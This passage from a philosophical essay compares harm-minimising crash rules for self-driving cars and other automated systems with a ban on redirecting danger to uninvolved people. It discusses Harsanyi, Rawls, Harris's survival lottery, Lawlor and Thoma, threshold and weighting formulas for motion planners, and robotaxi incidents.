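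This is a practical way to detect rule-breaking, but Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger. They also left responsibility out when they tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, because the simulated road users did not react to the car. Their results therefore do not show how well the planner handles responsibility.

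Even when a jaywalker is obviously at fault, death is out of proportion to jaywalking. Kauppinen can answer that the car is not punishing anyone. If the jaywalker and a careful pedestrian face the same harm and one of them must suffer it, the jaywalker's carelessness is a reasonable tie-breaker, but carelessness is a weaker reason for letting many people die. If thirty students had jumped over the wall, few people would be confident that Ricky should hit them all to spare Sven. Kauppinen allows other moral considerations, such as the need to avert a catastrophe, to override liability, but he does not say how many lives would be enough.

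Geisslinger and colleagues discount the risk to responsible people instead of ignoring it. If *R*ᵢ is the risk to person *i* and *r*ᵢ is that person's share of responsibility, which is always less than 1, the part of their calculation that minimises total risk works roughly like this:

> choose the action for which Σ (1 − *r*ᵢ) × *R*ᵢ is lowest

Suppose each jaywalker's share is 0.6 (an invented figure) and anyone the car hits has a 0.8 chance of dying. Two jaywalkers count as 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is less than the 0.8 for one pedestrian on the pavement, so the car should stay on course. Three jaywalkers count as 0.96, so it should swerve. The full planner also factors in how equally it distributes the risk and how badly it could hurt any one person. Discounting makes the response more proportionate, but it removes the side constraint, because enough jaywalkers will always outweigh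 the pedestrian.

Passengers complicate the idea of fault further. In another of Lawlor's cases, a motorcyclist with a passenger runs a red light, and a car can either hit the motorbike or swerve into a cyclist in the cycle lane. The passenger is as blameless as the cyclist. Lawlor answers that the motorcyclist was responsible for keeping her passenger safe, while the car is responsible for not endangering the cyclist. This settles what the car should do, but it makes the passenger suffer for somebody else's mistake, which Kauppinen thought unfair in Sven's case.

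Passengers in the failing car may be blameless too. A small child does not choose to travel, so she does not meet Kauppinen's conditions for responsibility. He would also excuse a driver who was the only person able to get a heart attack victim to hospital in time, since the driver could not reasonably have been expected to stay at home. A car that applied his test consistently would need information about who was on board and why they were travelling.

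In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) argues, much like Davnall, that cars should brake by default. A car that brakes in its lane does not have to classify anyone, though this is no help when the brakes have failed. Hölzer also warns that a system can reduce total crashes while shifting danger from people in vehicles to more vulnerable road users, so regulators would still need to check who was worse off.

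### Outsiders to a language-model agent

A language-model agent has a user, who gives it instructions, and usually an operator, the company that deploys it. The natural outsiders are people who have never dealt with either. Suppose an agent is defending a company's website against an online attack, and can save the site by diverting the traffic to a small hosting firm that also runs a clinic's emergency phone line. The clinic's patients are uninvolved on both of Hübner and White's definitions, because they would be safe if the agent did nothing and they have no part in the company's business.

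The agent that cuts power to one district to prevent a general blackout is a harder case. The residents are customers of the utility that operates the agent, so they are not outsiders in this sense. But buying electricity is a poor reason to lose protection, especially for someone on a home ventilator. The causal definition does not protect that person either if the general blackout would have reached the same district.

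It can also be hard to say what counts as doing nothing for an agent. A car that does nothing stays on its course. For an agent that has adjusted a dam's gates every hour for weeks, doing nothing could mean either leaving the gates where they are or continuing the hourly adjustments, and each choice might flood different people.

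## Does it matter that a machine's rule is fixed in advance?

An engineer writes a car's crash software before anyone is in the car's path. The people who will later be in the car, on the crossing or on the pavement do not yet know which of these places they will occupy. The strongest case for the harm-minimising rule starts from this ignorance. If all of them would choose the rule now out of self-interest alone, the person a car later hits has less reason to complain that the others sacrificed her.

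### What would self-interested people choose?

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller made this argument about self-driving cars in 2017. Hübner and White, who reject it, explain it in detail. Gogoll and Müller begin by asking what would happen if owners could choose how their cars behave in a crash.

Suppose cars have only two settings, a selfish one that protects the car's occupants whatever happens to others, and one that minimises harm to everybody. An owner is safer with the selfish setting whatever other owners choose. If they all minimise harm, their cars will sometimes sacrifice their occupants for her, and hers will never do the same for them. If they all choose the selfish setting, she avoids being the only one whose car would sacrifice her. Every owner can reason like this, so they all choose the selfish setting and end up less safe than if they had all minimised harm, which is a prisoner's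 dilemma. Even owners who would minimise harm if others did will eventually switch to avoid being exploited.

Pan's student slides on the argument, *Autonomous cars* (2022), give an example with three people in two cars. The expected number of deaths is 1.5 if the cars have selfish settings and 1 if a compulsory rule makes them minimise harm. The figures fit a crash in which one car holds two people, the other holds one, and each car is equally likely to be able to save itself at the other's expense. Someone who might be in any of the three seats has a one-in-two chance of dying if the cars are selfish and a one-in-three chance if they minimise harm.

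This is a good argument against letting owners choose, but a compulsory ban on redirecting harm would also stop them from competing to protect themselves. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics setting, whether personal or compulsory, which would stop this competition too. Gogoll and Müller therefore need a further argument to show that the common rule should minimise deaths. They argue that people cannot know what position they will occupy in a future accident, so each should treat every position as equally likely and will then want the rule that harms the fewest people.

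The economist John Harsanyi had used the same reasoning in 1953 to defend a utilitarian distribution of resources. He imagined someone choosing between societies with an equal chance of being any of their *N* members. If *U*ᵢ is how well off person *i* would be, then:

> expected utility = Σ (1/*N*) × *U*ᵢ = (Σ *U*ᵢ) / *N* = average utility

So a self-interested person in this position would choose the society with the highest average utility. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes his view that rational impartial preferences must follow "the arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals in the society". If *D* people die in crashes each year under some rule, and I am equally likely to be any of *N* people, my yearly risk of dying in one is *D*/*N*, so the rule with the fewest deaths is the safest for me.

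The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society, but he thought they would be more cautious. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) describes Derek Leben's proposal to program cars on Rawls's model. People who did not know whether they would be passengers or pedestrians would choose "maximin", the rule of making the worst outcome for anyone as mild as possible.

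Maximin and the minimising rule can conflict. Suppose a car must hit either a pedestrian, who would have a 0.7 chance of dying, or another car with four people in it, who would each have a 0.2 chance. The minimising rule requires hitting the pedestrian, because that means 0.7 expected deaths rather than 0.8. Maximin, applied to each person's chance of dying, requires hitting the other car, where nobody's chance is above 0.2. If the choice is between two people on the road and one on the pavement, all equally likely to die if hit, maximin ranks the two options equally. Geisslinger and colleagues include both principles in their planner, but somebody still has to decide how to weight them.

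Experiments have not settled what people choose behind a veil of ignorance. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019), people who first reasoned this way were more likely to favour the greater good in several decisions, including one about policy on self-driving cars. The researchers ruled out some other explanations, such as a general effect of taking another person's perspective. But when researchers at Google DeepMind asked people to choose principles for AI systems behind a veil, participants tended to prioritise the least advantaged, according to *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the “veil of ignorance”* (Dolan, 2023). The results are compatible because the decisions were different, and together they suggest that a veil makes people more impartial but does not always lead them to minimise total harm.

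### The equal-risk condition

Hübner and White explain that Harsanyi imposes ignorance as a moral requirement, to make the choice fair, while Gogoll and Müller treat it as a fact about real people. Real people are only partly ignorant, however. Nobody knows whether she will be in a crash, but a woman who walks everywhere knows that she won't be a passenger.

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving allowed for this by requiring that software designed to minimise the number of victims reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Such software would have been in the interest even of the people it later sacrificed, before anyone could identify them. Compulsory vaccination is in the interest even of the few people it harms for the same reason.

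An invented town of 1,000,000 people shows why this equal-risk condition matters. Each year, its cars have 100 emergencies in which they can either stay on course and kill two of their riders or swerve and kill one pedestrian. If everyone rides and walks the same amount, a rule of always swerving cuts each person's yearly risk of being killed in these emergencies from 200 in a million to 100 in a million. Everyone gains equally, so it is hard to see what objection anyone could have to the rule beforehand.

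Now suppose that 200,000 of the townspeople never ride, although they walk as much as everyone else. The yearly risks per million people are then:

| | Riders (800,000) | Non-riders (200,000) | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars hold their course | 250 | 0 | 200 |
| Cars swerve | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The minimising rule still halves the number of deaths, but it does so by exposing the non-riders to a new danger, so it does not meet the equal-risk condition.

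It would also fail in a town where everybody rides a little. Suppose someone rides *r* times as much as the average person and walks *w* times as much. Her risk is 200*r* in a million if the cars hold their course and 100*w* in a million if they swerve, so she gains from the minimising rule only if *w* is less than 2*r*. If she rides half as much as the average and walks twice as much, the rule doubles her risk from 100 to 200 in a million. In a real town, many of the people whose risk rises would probably be those who cannot afford to ride.

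Taken literally, the condition is too strict. Seat belts benefit people who drive every day more than people who drive once a month, and nobody thinks this makes them unfair. A more reasonable test is that nobody's risk should rise. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin defend a test of this kind in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2014).

Suppose self-driving cars saved 20,000 of the 32,000 people who die on America's roads each year, but killed 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. Deaths would halve, but the philosopher Patrick Lin found this exchange of victims troubling. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that whether a measure is in somebody's interest depends on the chances when the decision is made, not on what happens later. A traveller who flies because flying is safer than going by boat has chosen well even if the plane crashes. But they accept that raising the risk for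 an identifiable group would be a major ethical problem, and the non-riders in the town are such a group.

A defender of the minimising rule could point out that it makes the town more equal. Everyone ends up with a risk of 100 in a million, whereas before the riders had 250 and the non-riders none. Maximin, applied to these yearly risks, also favours the swerve, because the worst-off people are the riders in cars that hold their course. This is a fair point against anyone whose only concern is equality. But the non-riders object to taking on some of the danger of an activity that gives them nothing, even though they are in no more danger than their neighbours. Goodall thinks that a road user's exposure to risk should take account of vulnerability, voluntariness and consent, and the non-riders have a good case on all three.

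### Could anything make up for the extra risk?

The riders could compensate the non-riders for their added risk. In the town, the minimising rule saves 120 riders a year and kills 20 non-riders, so it saves six times as many people as it kills. If people would accept $10 (an invented price) for each extra one-in-a-million risk of death, each non-rider would want $1,000 a year. An annual charge of $250 on each rider would cover this, and each rider would get a reduction in risk that they value at $1,500. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose a similar fund for accident costs, paid for by all users of self-driving cars through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on mileage.

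Payment would make the arrangement fairer, but it would not satisfy the equal-risk condition, because the non-riders would still be in more danger. Some might also refuse the risk at any price. The town's cars would then somehow have to recognise them on the pavement and avoid them, or the town would have to force them to accept the risk in exchange for money.

A safer road system might compensate non-riders without payment. Suppose that human drivers used to kill 150 pedestrians a year in the town, and that self-driving cars reduce this to 15, not counting the emergencies. Even if swerving then kills another 100, a non-rider's yearly risk has fallen from 150 in a million to 115 in a million, so nobody is worse off than they were with human drivers.

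But the same cars with a ban on redirecting harm would leave her with a risk of only 15. The improvement comes from better driving, which she could have without the swerving. A defender would have to show that the better driving depends on allowing the swerving, perhaps because people would not ride in cars that failed to protect the larger group. If the cars would be equally popular with a ban, the wider gain in safety gives non-riders no reason to accept the swerve.

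The vaccination analogy has a further weakness. A nurse does not know which child will react badly to a vaccine, and she would not give it to a particular child if a test showed that it would kill that child. In an emergency, the car's sensors have already detected the pedestrian when the software steers toward her. A defender can answer that somebody becomes identifiable at the last moment in every emergency, so a rule that always spared that person would never save anyone, and people choosing in advance would not want it. This answer is consistent, but it would also justify much more than letting cars swerve into pedestrians.

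### The survival lottery

In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), Harris imagined a society with perfect transplant surgery in which everyone has a number. Whenever two or more patients are dying for lack of organs, and no natural death has supplied any, a computer picks a healthy person at random. Doctors kill that person and give the organs to the patients. Since each killing saves at least two people, everyone's chance of living to old age might increase.

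Hübner and White object that Gogoll and Müller's reasoning supports this lottery too. People who do not know whether they will be healthy or ill should vote for it out of self-interest, just as people who do not know whether they will be riding or walking should vote for cars that swerve. In both cases one death prevents two. The lottery also spreads the danger of being sacrificed more evenly, because every healthy person has the same chance of being picked, whereas people who walk a lot are more exposed to swerving cars. Yet most people would be horrified by the lottery. If they are right, lowering everyone's risk beforehand is not enough to justify killing people under a rule.

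A defender could accept the lottery, as Harris thought utilitarians should. He argued that it need not frighten people, since their chance of being picked might be smaller than their chance of dying on the roads, which most people don't worry much about. He also considered an objection similar to the ban on redirecting harm, that doctors could take organs from one dying patient to save another instead of involving "third parties". Harris replied that this would treat unlucky people as a class whose lives matter less than other people's, when under the lottery they would be no more certain to die than anyone else.

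That reply is a serious challenge to the ban, which also leaves people to die because of where a danger happens to be heading. But a supporter of the ban can still say that the two people in the road matter as much as the one on the pavement. The ban would protect the two in the same way if they were on the pavement and she were in the road. Before the emergency, all three have the same protection, because the ban limits what a machine may do to any of them.

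Peter Singer rejected the lottery for reasons that a defender of the minimising rule can share. *Utility and the Survival Lottery* (Singer 1977) accepts that killing one person to save four is not wrong in itself, but argues that the lottery would make people careless about their health. Someone who likes rich food could eat as much as he wanted, knowing that when his heart failed he could get one from a healthier person. Harris wanted to exclude patients who had brought their illness on themselves. Singer thought this was hopeless, because smoking, drinking, sugar, eggs, lack of exercise and dangerous driving can all contribute. Over time the community's health would decline, and the lottery might lead to more deaths than it prevented.

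Cars that swerve would create a much weaker incentive of this kind, since few people would step into traffic in the hope that a car would hit somebody else. So Singer's argument lets a minimiser oppose the lottery and still support the swerve. But on this argument, the lottery is wrong only if it would make people eat less carefully. If everyone stayed careful, the computer could pick donors, which many people would find just as horrifying.

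Singer also suggested that the lottery could avoid any unfairness by being voluntary, with benefits and risks only for members. Car owners could form a similar club. When it would save more lives, their cars would swerve toward other members' cars, but never toward outsiders. This would be close to a ban on redirecting harm under Hübner and White's contextual definition, which protects people who take no part in motor traffic. Unlike the minimising rule, the club would let a pedestrian opt out of the risk that a car will swerve into her to save others.

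The defender's best answer is probably to borrow a distinction from the trolley problem. The lottery saves people by using its victim's body, while a swerving car would save just as many people if the pavement were empty. The defender could then say that a rule is acceptable if it lowers everyone's risk, as judged beforehand, and does not use anybody as a means. This permits the swerve when the equal-risk condition holds and still forbids the lottery.

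A defender who adds a moral limit to rule out the lottery can no longer justify the rule by self-interest alone. People who care only about their own chances of survival have no reason to mind whether a rule kills them by using them or by diverting a danger toward them. Hübner and White make the same point about bystanders, arguing that the theory has no principled way to leave them out, because a self-interested person might turn out to be one. Gogoll and Müller acknowledged in a footnote that they had not settled whether "all people affected" included pedestrians. Once a defender has added one moral limit, supporters of the ban can ask why there should not be another to protect bystanders.

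### A bystander may turn the trolley, but a car should not swerve

Lawlor argues that cars should hold their course even if we assume that a bystander may turn the trolley. He adds a third track to the usual case, so that the bystander can leave the trolley to kill five people, turn it right and kill one, or turn it left and kill a different one. Anyone who accepts turning it right has no obvious reason to object to turning it left. But in his case of the seven pedestrians, swerving onto the pavement seems clearly worse than swerving into the other lane, although one person would die either way. Lawlor's explanation is that the pavement is a safe space.

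Rules about who belongs where help road users stay safe, which gives supporters of the ban a reason to oppose diverting danger on roads, even if doing so is sometimes permissible elsewhere. But the argument also applies to human drivers, so it is not really about machines. It applies much less to a flood or a runaway train, unless the authorities have designated safe places in advance.

Lawlor also answers the argument from self-interest. Even if swerving reduces the average risk, it may increase the risk for people who are more careful than average, since a car might sacrifice a cautious pedestrian to save several reckless ones. If cars stay out of safe spaces, people have more control over their own safety, because they can stay on the pavement and cross only where it is safe. Hübner and White add that other drivers can more easily predict a car that follows fixed limits than one that always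 recalculates the best outcome.

Control over one's own safety is worth something, but probably not a doubling of the risk of death. In the version of the town where everyone rides and walks alike, a person who preferred the ban for the control it gives would accept a yearly risk of 200 in a million instead of 100. Harris's remark about the roads also applies here, since people already live with a good deal of danger they cannot control.

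Lawlor suggests that the ban might save lives overall by giving people a stronger incentive to be careful. In the town, the ban would have to prevent half of the emergencies to match the minimising rule, because 50 emergencies that each kill two people cause as many deaths as 100 that each kill one. If the emergencies come from mechanical failures, more careful pedestrians would prevent none of them. The suggestion is more plausible when reckless pedestrians cause the danger, but they already have a strong incentive to be careful. Lawlor puts more weight on moral reasons. He thinks it can be rational for a patient who needs a transplant to vote against killing people for their organs, even though he may die as a result.

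Lawlor's view can require a car to accept far more expected deaths to spare a bystander a small risk. In one of his cases, a truck suddenly appears in front of a self-driving car with five passengers. If the car does not swerve, there is a 90% chance of a collision, which would give each passenger a 40% chance of dying. If it swerves, there is a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian, who would then have a 10% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is therefore 1.8 if the car holds course and 0.01 if it swerves. Lawlor thinks the car should still not swerve, because a 1% chance of death is far from negligible. He compares the pedestrian to a patient who, without consenting, is put through a procedure with a 1% chance of killing him so that a surgeon can save five others.

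The comparison is weaker than it looks because the surgeon uses the patient's body and could have asked for his consent, while the car does not use anyone's body and could not have asked for consent. Lawlor grants that the cases differ, but thinks his opponents must show that the differences matter enough. Since one side has 180 times as many expected deaths as the other, it seems fairer to ask Lawlor to show that the differences do not matter enough.

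### One choice repeated across many machines

If the town had 100 such truck emergencies a year, holding course would kill about 180 passengers and swerving would kill about one pedestrian. A pedestrian in one of these emergencies would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying if the truck swerved, but each resident's yearly risk of dying would rise by only about one in a million. A designer could call the risk large or tiny, depending on which figure she used.

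The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that this choice of perspective is one of the main ways machines change moral decisions. A human driver decides once, while a designer decides how thousands of cars will behave in similar situations. Before such machines existed, often nobody had to make that kind of decision.

Thoma illustrates this with a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The risky choice saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks someone facing the decision once could reasonably prefer to be sure of saving one. If a designer has to settle 100 such cases at once, always taking the safe option saves 100 people. Always taking the risky one saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of doing worse, so the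 caution that was reasonable in a single case now looks like a mistake.

This supports using expected deaths in both rules under debate, since the ban also minimises them after excluding certain actions. It gives less support to dropping the ban, because the rescue centre only chooses whom to help, and everyone it fails to save was already in danger. Repeating the choice means that the designer should not worry much about bad luck, but it does not show that she may kill one person to save two.

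Repetition also makes the harm more certain. One swerve with a 1% chance of killing a pedestrian will probably kill nobody, but 1,000 such swerves will almost certainly kill someone, and on average ten people. A driver who swerves once can say she took a small chance in an emergency, but a manufacturer with a large fleet knows that its rule will kill pedestrians, even if it doesn't know which ones. This knowledge alone does not make the rule wrong, just as knowing that a higher speed limit will cause deaths does not alone make the limit wrong. But the manufacturer cannot defend its rule by appealing to the small risk in each case.

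Thoma does not think the aggregate perspective is always right. If a car acts on behalf of its user, it seems natural to ask what that person could reasonably choose in a single emergency, whereas the total over many emergencies seems more relevant if the car acts on behalf of a designer or a regulator. Redirecting harm also affects the pedestrian, on whose behalf the car does not act at all.

The argument from ignorance works best when a rule covers many similar emergencies and people cannot tell in advance whether they will be among those saved or those harmed. It hardly applies to a single dam whose controller would flood a valley to protect a city. People in the valley know that the water will always come to them, so a rule that minimises deaths raises their risk from the day it is adopted. Thousands of companies may use agents built on one language model, but the emergencies could be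 as different as an attack on a website and a failing power grid. Nobody could make a table like the one for the town, so people could not work out beforehand whether the rule was in their interest.

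## How could a ban be written into a machine, and where would it break?

Engineers cannot program the ban on redirecting harm as first stated, because nearly everything a machine does puts somebody in slight danger. They have to replace "danger" with a number, and they can do so in several ways that lead the machine to different choices.

### Four rules and one emergency

Suppose two people have stepped in front of a car that cannot stop in time. It can brake in its lane, swerve onto a grass verge or swerve onto the pavement. A hedge hides part of the verge, so there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody is there, and a one-in-five chance that the car would kill that person. A pedestrian is in plain view on the pavement and would also have a one-in-five chance of dying. "Uninvolved" here means that the car would miss the person if it braked in its lane. The expected deaths, all invented, are:

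| Action | Involved people | Uninvolved people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake straight | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Swerve to the verge | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Swerve to the pavement | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

If *I* stands for expected deaths among involved people and *U* for expected deaths among uninvolved people, a designer could choose any of these rules:

- minimising rule: take the action with the lowest *I* + *U*;
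- absolute ban: take the lowest *I* among actions with *U* = 0;
- ban above a threshold *t*: take the lowest *I* + *U* among actions with *U* no higher than *t*;
- extra weight *w* on uninvolved people: take the lowest *I* + *wU*.

The minimising rule sends the car onto the pavement, because 0.25 is the lowest total. The absolute ban makes it brake, since both swerves endanger somebody new. A threshold of 0.05 rules out the pavement but not the verge, and the car takes the verge because its total of 0.32 is lower than the 1.2 for braking.

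The result of the weighting rule depends on *w*. The verge beats the pavement if

> 0.3 + 0.02*w* < 0.05 + 0.2*w*, so *w* > 0.25 / 0.18 ≈ 1.4

and it beats braking if

> 0.3 + 0.02*w* < 1.2, so *w* < 0.9 / 0.02 = 45

The car therefore takes the verge if an uninvolved life counts for between about 1.4 and 45 times as much as an involved one. Even a weight of 1.5 is enough to keep it off the pavement. The absolute ban allows 0.9 extra deaths among the people in the road to avoid 0.02 on the verge, a trade that few people who want to protect bystanders would accept.

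The threshold and the weight lead to the same choice here, but only the threshold is a side constraint, so they would lead to different choices if the car were heading for a crowd. If the involved deaths were ten times higher, at 12, 3 and 0.5, a weight of 5 would give the verge a score of 3.1 and the pavement 1.5, so the car would mount the pavement. With a threshold of 0.05, it would still take the verge, however large the crowd was.

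With a threshold, though, tiny differences in risk can have large effects. If the risk on the verge were 0.051 instead of 0.02, the car would have to brake, and about 0.9 more people would die on average because the risk was 0.001 over the threshold. Goodall suggests a smoother approach for risk calculations in general, in which the value of a life rises steeply as death becomes more certain. The US Department of Transportation recommended valuing a prevented death at $9.4 million when ranking safety improvements, but nobody thinks that paying that sum would make it legal to kill someone. Goodall's approach would work like a threshold without the sudden jump if it applied only to uninvolved people. Applied to everybody, it would mainly help the two people in the road, who each have a 0.6 chance of dying if the car brakes.

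Published motion planners mostly use weights. Tolksdorf and colleagues tested a planner that weighs the car's own risk against everyone else's, and Geisslinger and colleagues' planner combines weights with a maximum acceptable risk. The Ford and Stanford planner is closest to a ban because its duty of care envelopes are limits, not penalties.

### When the ban rules out everything

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, considers adding absolute prohibitions to a machine's other principles. A machine barred from any behaviour with a nonzero chance of causing serious harm could not act at all, because virtually everything it might do has such a chance.

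How badly this affects the ban depends on who counts as uninvolved. If they are the people a default action would miss, the default is always permitted, because added danger is measured against it. An absolute ban would then let the car brake in its lane and do almost nothing else. If they are the people who take no part in motor traffic, the ban may leave no permitted action, for example when a car without brakes has a café ahead, a bus stop on its left and a playground on its right.

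When every option is above the threshold, D'Alessandro points out, the threshold alone gives no reason to prefer the less harmful of two prohibited acts, yet a machine forced to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction should cause the thousand deaths. Goodall makes a similar point with Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround*, in which a robot that must both obey orders and protect itself gets stuck in a loop when an order is dangerous. A car whose rules recommended no action might stop, which is often unsafe on a fast road.

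The ban therefore needs a fallback, and the obvious one is to choose whatever puts uninvolved people in the least danger and consider everyone else only to break ties. But a strict order of priority can lead to reckless choices. Goodall discusses a proposal under which a car avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Such a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle instead of braking and having a minor collision. Under the fallback, a car would likewise accept the deaths of any number of people in the road to cut a bystander's risk from two in ten thousand to one in ten thousand.

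A better version would combine a threshold with a weight:

> if any action has *U* no higher than *t*, choose the one among them with the lowest *I* + *wU*; if none does, choose the action with the lowest *I* + *wU* overall

This is close to what Barrington, whom D'Alessandro quotes, asks of any such theory. It should prohibit acts that are likely enough to breach a duty, whatever their consequences, but let good consequences justify small risks of a breach. When a breach is unavoidable, the theory should require it to be as mild as possible. D'Alessandro thinks that no theory has yet won wide acceptance, and objects that any threshold will be arbitrary. A threshold of 0.05 is arbitrary, but so are speed limits and drivers' legal blood alcohol limits. An arbitrary number is tolerable if somebody accountable chooses and publishes it.

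### Small risks that add up

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a deeper problem for thresholds in 2006. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. Shooting him is absolutely wrong if he is innocent, but nobody can be sure whether he is. Suppose a rule permits the shot when the chance that he is innocent is below some threshold, and the chance is just below it. Now a second skier, equally likely to be innocent, threatens ten other people on another slope. The rule permits each shot on its own. But the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is above the threshold, so the rule seems to forbid shooting both.

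The same thing happens with cars. If the threshold is 0.05, a car may swerve in a way that gives one pedestrian a 0.04 chance of dying, and later do the same to a second pedestrian. The chance that at least one of them dies is 1 − 0.96², or about 0.078. A regulator who judged each swerve separately would approve both, even though the risk over the whole journey exceeds the threshold.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that a moral constraint protects individuals, so there is no reason to add up risks to different people. This seems the right answer for a supporter of the ban, who objects to what the machine does to each person. It also suggests applying the threshold to each uninvolved person's chance of dying, not to the sum. A manoeuvre that gave each of a hundred people a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying would have a *U* of 0.1, twice the threshold,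 although none of them would be in much danger.

But the reply does not help when the risks fall on the same person. A planner recalculates the car's path many times a second. Suppose it moves the car toward the pavement in ten small steps, each of which raises a pedestrian's chance of dying by 0.02. Every step passes the test if the planner compares it only with the step before, yet together they raise her risk by 0.2, an increase the threshold was supposed to prevent. The planner has to measure the risk added by the whole manoeuvre from a fixed starting point.

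A rule could also cap the total risk that each car or company imposes on uninvolved people each year, but this would treat people unequally. A car might swerve toward a pedestrian in March, when it was well below the cap, and protect another in an identical emergency in December, when it had reached the cap.

### Measured against what?

A fixed baseline is hard to define for a system that is already steering. Suppose the car has begun to swerve toward the verge to avoid the two people in the road when its camera picks up a jogger behind the hedge. If the baseline is what would happen if the wheels stayed as they are, the jogger is already in danger and the two people are safe, so the ban forbids the car to turn back. If the baseline is the car's course before it swerved, the jogger is the uninvolved one, and the ban requires the car to turn back toward the two. So the planner could change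 whom the ban protects merely by starting a manoeuvre.

Engineers could prevent this by fixing the baseline when the planner first predicts a collision. The jogger would then keep her protection. But people move, and a prediction made two seconds earlier may be wrong about who would have been hit. A simpler solution is to name a default manoeuvre in advance, such as braking in the lane, and recalculate its effects as the emergency develops. This at least gives an investigator something definite to check after a crash.

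Stopping is a natural default, but it isn't always harmless. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes robotaxis in San Francisco that stopped when they met something they could not handle. City officials reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews, and the fire department later put the figure at 74. Nobody has shown conclusively that these incidents hurt anyone, but a car that stops to avoid its own crash and blocks a fire engine puts somebody else at risk.

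For a dam or a power grid, the default could be a published operating plan. The ban would then stop the software from departing from the plan in ways that endanger people the plan keeps safe. This works for an agent that constantly adjusts its controls, where "doing nothing" has no clear meaning, but it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the plan. If the plan already floods the same few farms whenever the river is high, the families there don't count as uninvolved, so the ban doesn't protect them.

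### People in the wrong place

All four rules rely on the car's estimate of where people are. In Goodall's example, a car estimates a 90% chance that a pedestrian is on the sidewalk ahead and a 70% chance that she will run into the road, which multiply to a 63% chance that somebody will end up in front of the car. Her involvement is therefore only a probability, so the ban needs a rule for when she stops being a bystander. A car that treated her as involved from the start would deny her the ban's protection merely because she might run into the road.

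A single sensor reading of the hidden part of the verge can decide whether the car may swerve. With a one-in-ten chance that somebody is behind the hedge, the risk is 0.02, and a threshold of 0.05 allows the swerve. If the car then detects a person there, the risk rises to 0.2 and the threshold forbids the swerve. If it instead detects that the verge is empty, even the absolute ban allows the swerve.

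A ban that applied only to people the car had detected would give a car with poor sensors more freedom to swerve than a better car, because it would detect fewer bystanders. Designers can avoid this by treating hidden ground as possibly occupied, as with the figure of 0.02, but then they need good estimates of how often people stand behind hedges.

A rule about whom to endanger cannot protect someone the car's software is not tracking. One robotaxi following an articulated bus tracked only the front half and ran into the back half. In a case that Koopman and Widen describe, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but struck her. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of her and pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her underneath. Pulling over would normally have been the cautious choice, and the ban would have had no effect because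 the software registered nobody to protect. Koopman and Widen say that a vehicle which has just hit someone should not move until it has established where that person is. The planner can follow that rule even when it has no correct estimate of the person's location.

### What average figures hide

Such failures can occur in cars that are safer than human drivers overall. Car companies often promote a "positive risk balance", meaning that automated cars cause less total harm than human drivers would. Koopman and Widen trace the idea to the German ethics commission's report, and note that the industry usually cites it without the report's other limits. They argue that a positive risk balance is not enough, partly because a lower total can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Eleven of the 74 incidents that the San Francisco fire department reported happened in or near the Tenderloin,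 a small and poor district. The district is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency crews, which explains at least some of the concentration, but the overall balance would not show the pattern whatever its cause.

The engineering standard ISO 26262 allows for other kinds of limits. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". Koopman and Widen say that in practice, companies consider hazards one at a time and reduce the risk from each until it seems acceptable. A newer standard, UL 4600, recommends also adding the risks together. Neither method alone would show whether a car had moved a danger onto someone who would otherwise have been safe from it.

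A regulator can forbid a specific manoeuvre even in a car that is safer than most drivers. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration required a recall of a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. According to Koopman and Widen, the agency has not historically considered a vehicle's net effect on safety in such decisions. This is a useful precedent for the ban, but an imperfect one, since rolling through a stop sign breaks a traffic law that everyone already accepts.

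Research on motion planners has the same weakness as the industry's figures. Tolksdorf and colleagues reported average reductions in risk to others, so in a few scenarios the car may still have exposed someone to a danger he would not otherwise have faced. To test a planner against the ban, researchers would have to report the highest risk it imposed on any person whom the default manoeuvre would have spared.

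### Double effect as a computer program

Some computer scientists have tried to give machines the moral distinctions themselves. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, translated that doctrine into formal logic. Their program approves an action only if it meets four conditions:

- nothing in the system's list of duties forbids the action;
- its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than a set amount;
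- the agent intends at least one of the good effects and none of the bad ones;
- no bad effect is a means to a good one.

A fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, was left for later because it was too hard to compute.

The program decides whether a death is a means to a rescue by deleting every statement about the victim from its description of the world and checking whether the rescue still works. This puts into code Thomson's test of imagining that the victim vanishes. In a trial with a trolley heading for two people, the program approved switching the trolley to a side track, where it would kill one person, but rejected pushing that person in front of it.

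The result is impressive as logic, but the program permits exactly the kind of diversion that the ban forbids. It would presumably also let a car swerve onto the pavement, because the pedestrian there is not being used as a means to anything. A designer could add the ban to the list of duties in the first condition, so that the program would apply it before checking anyone's intentions.

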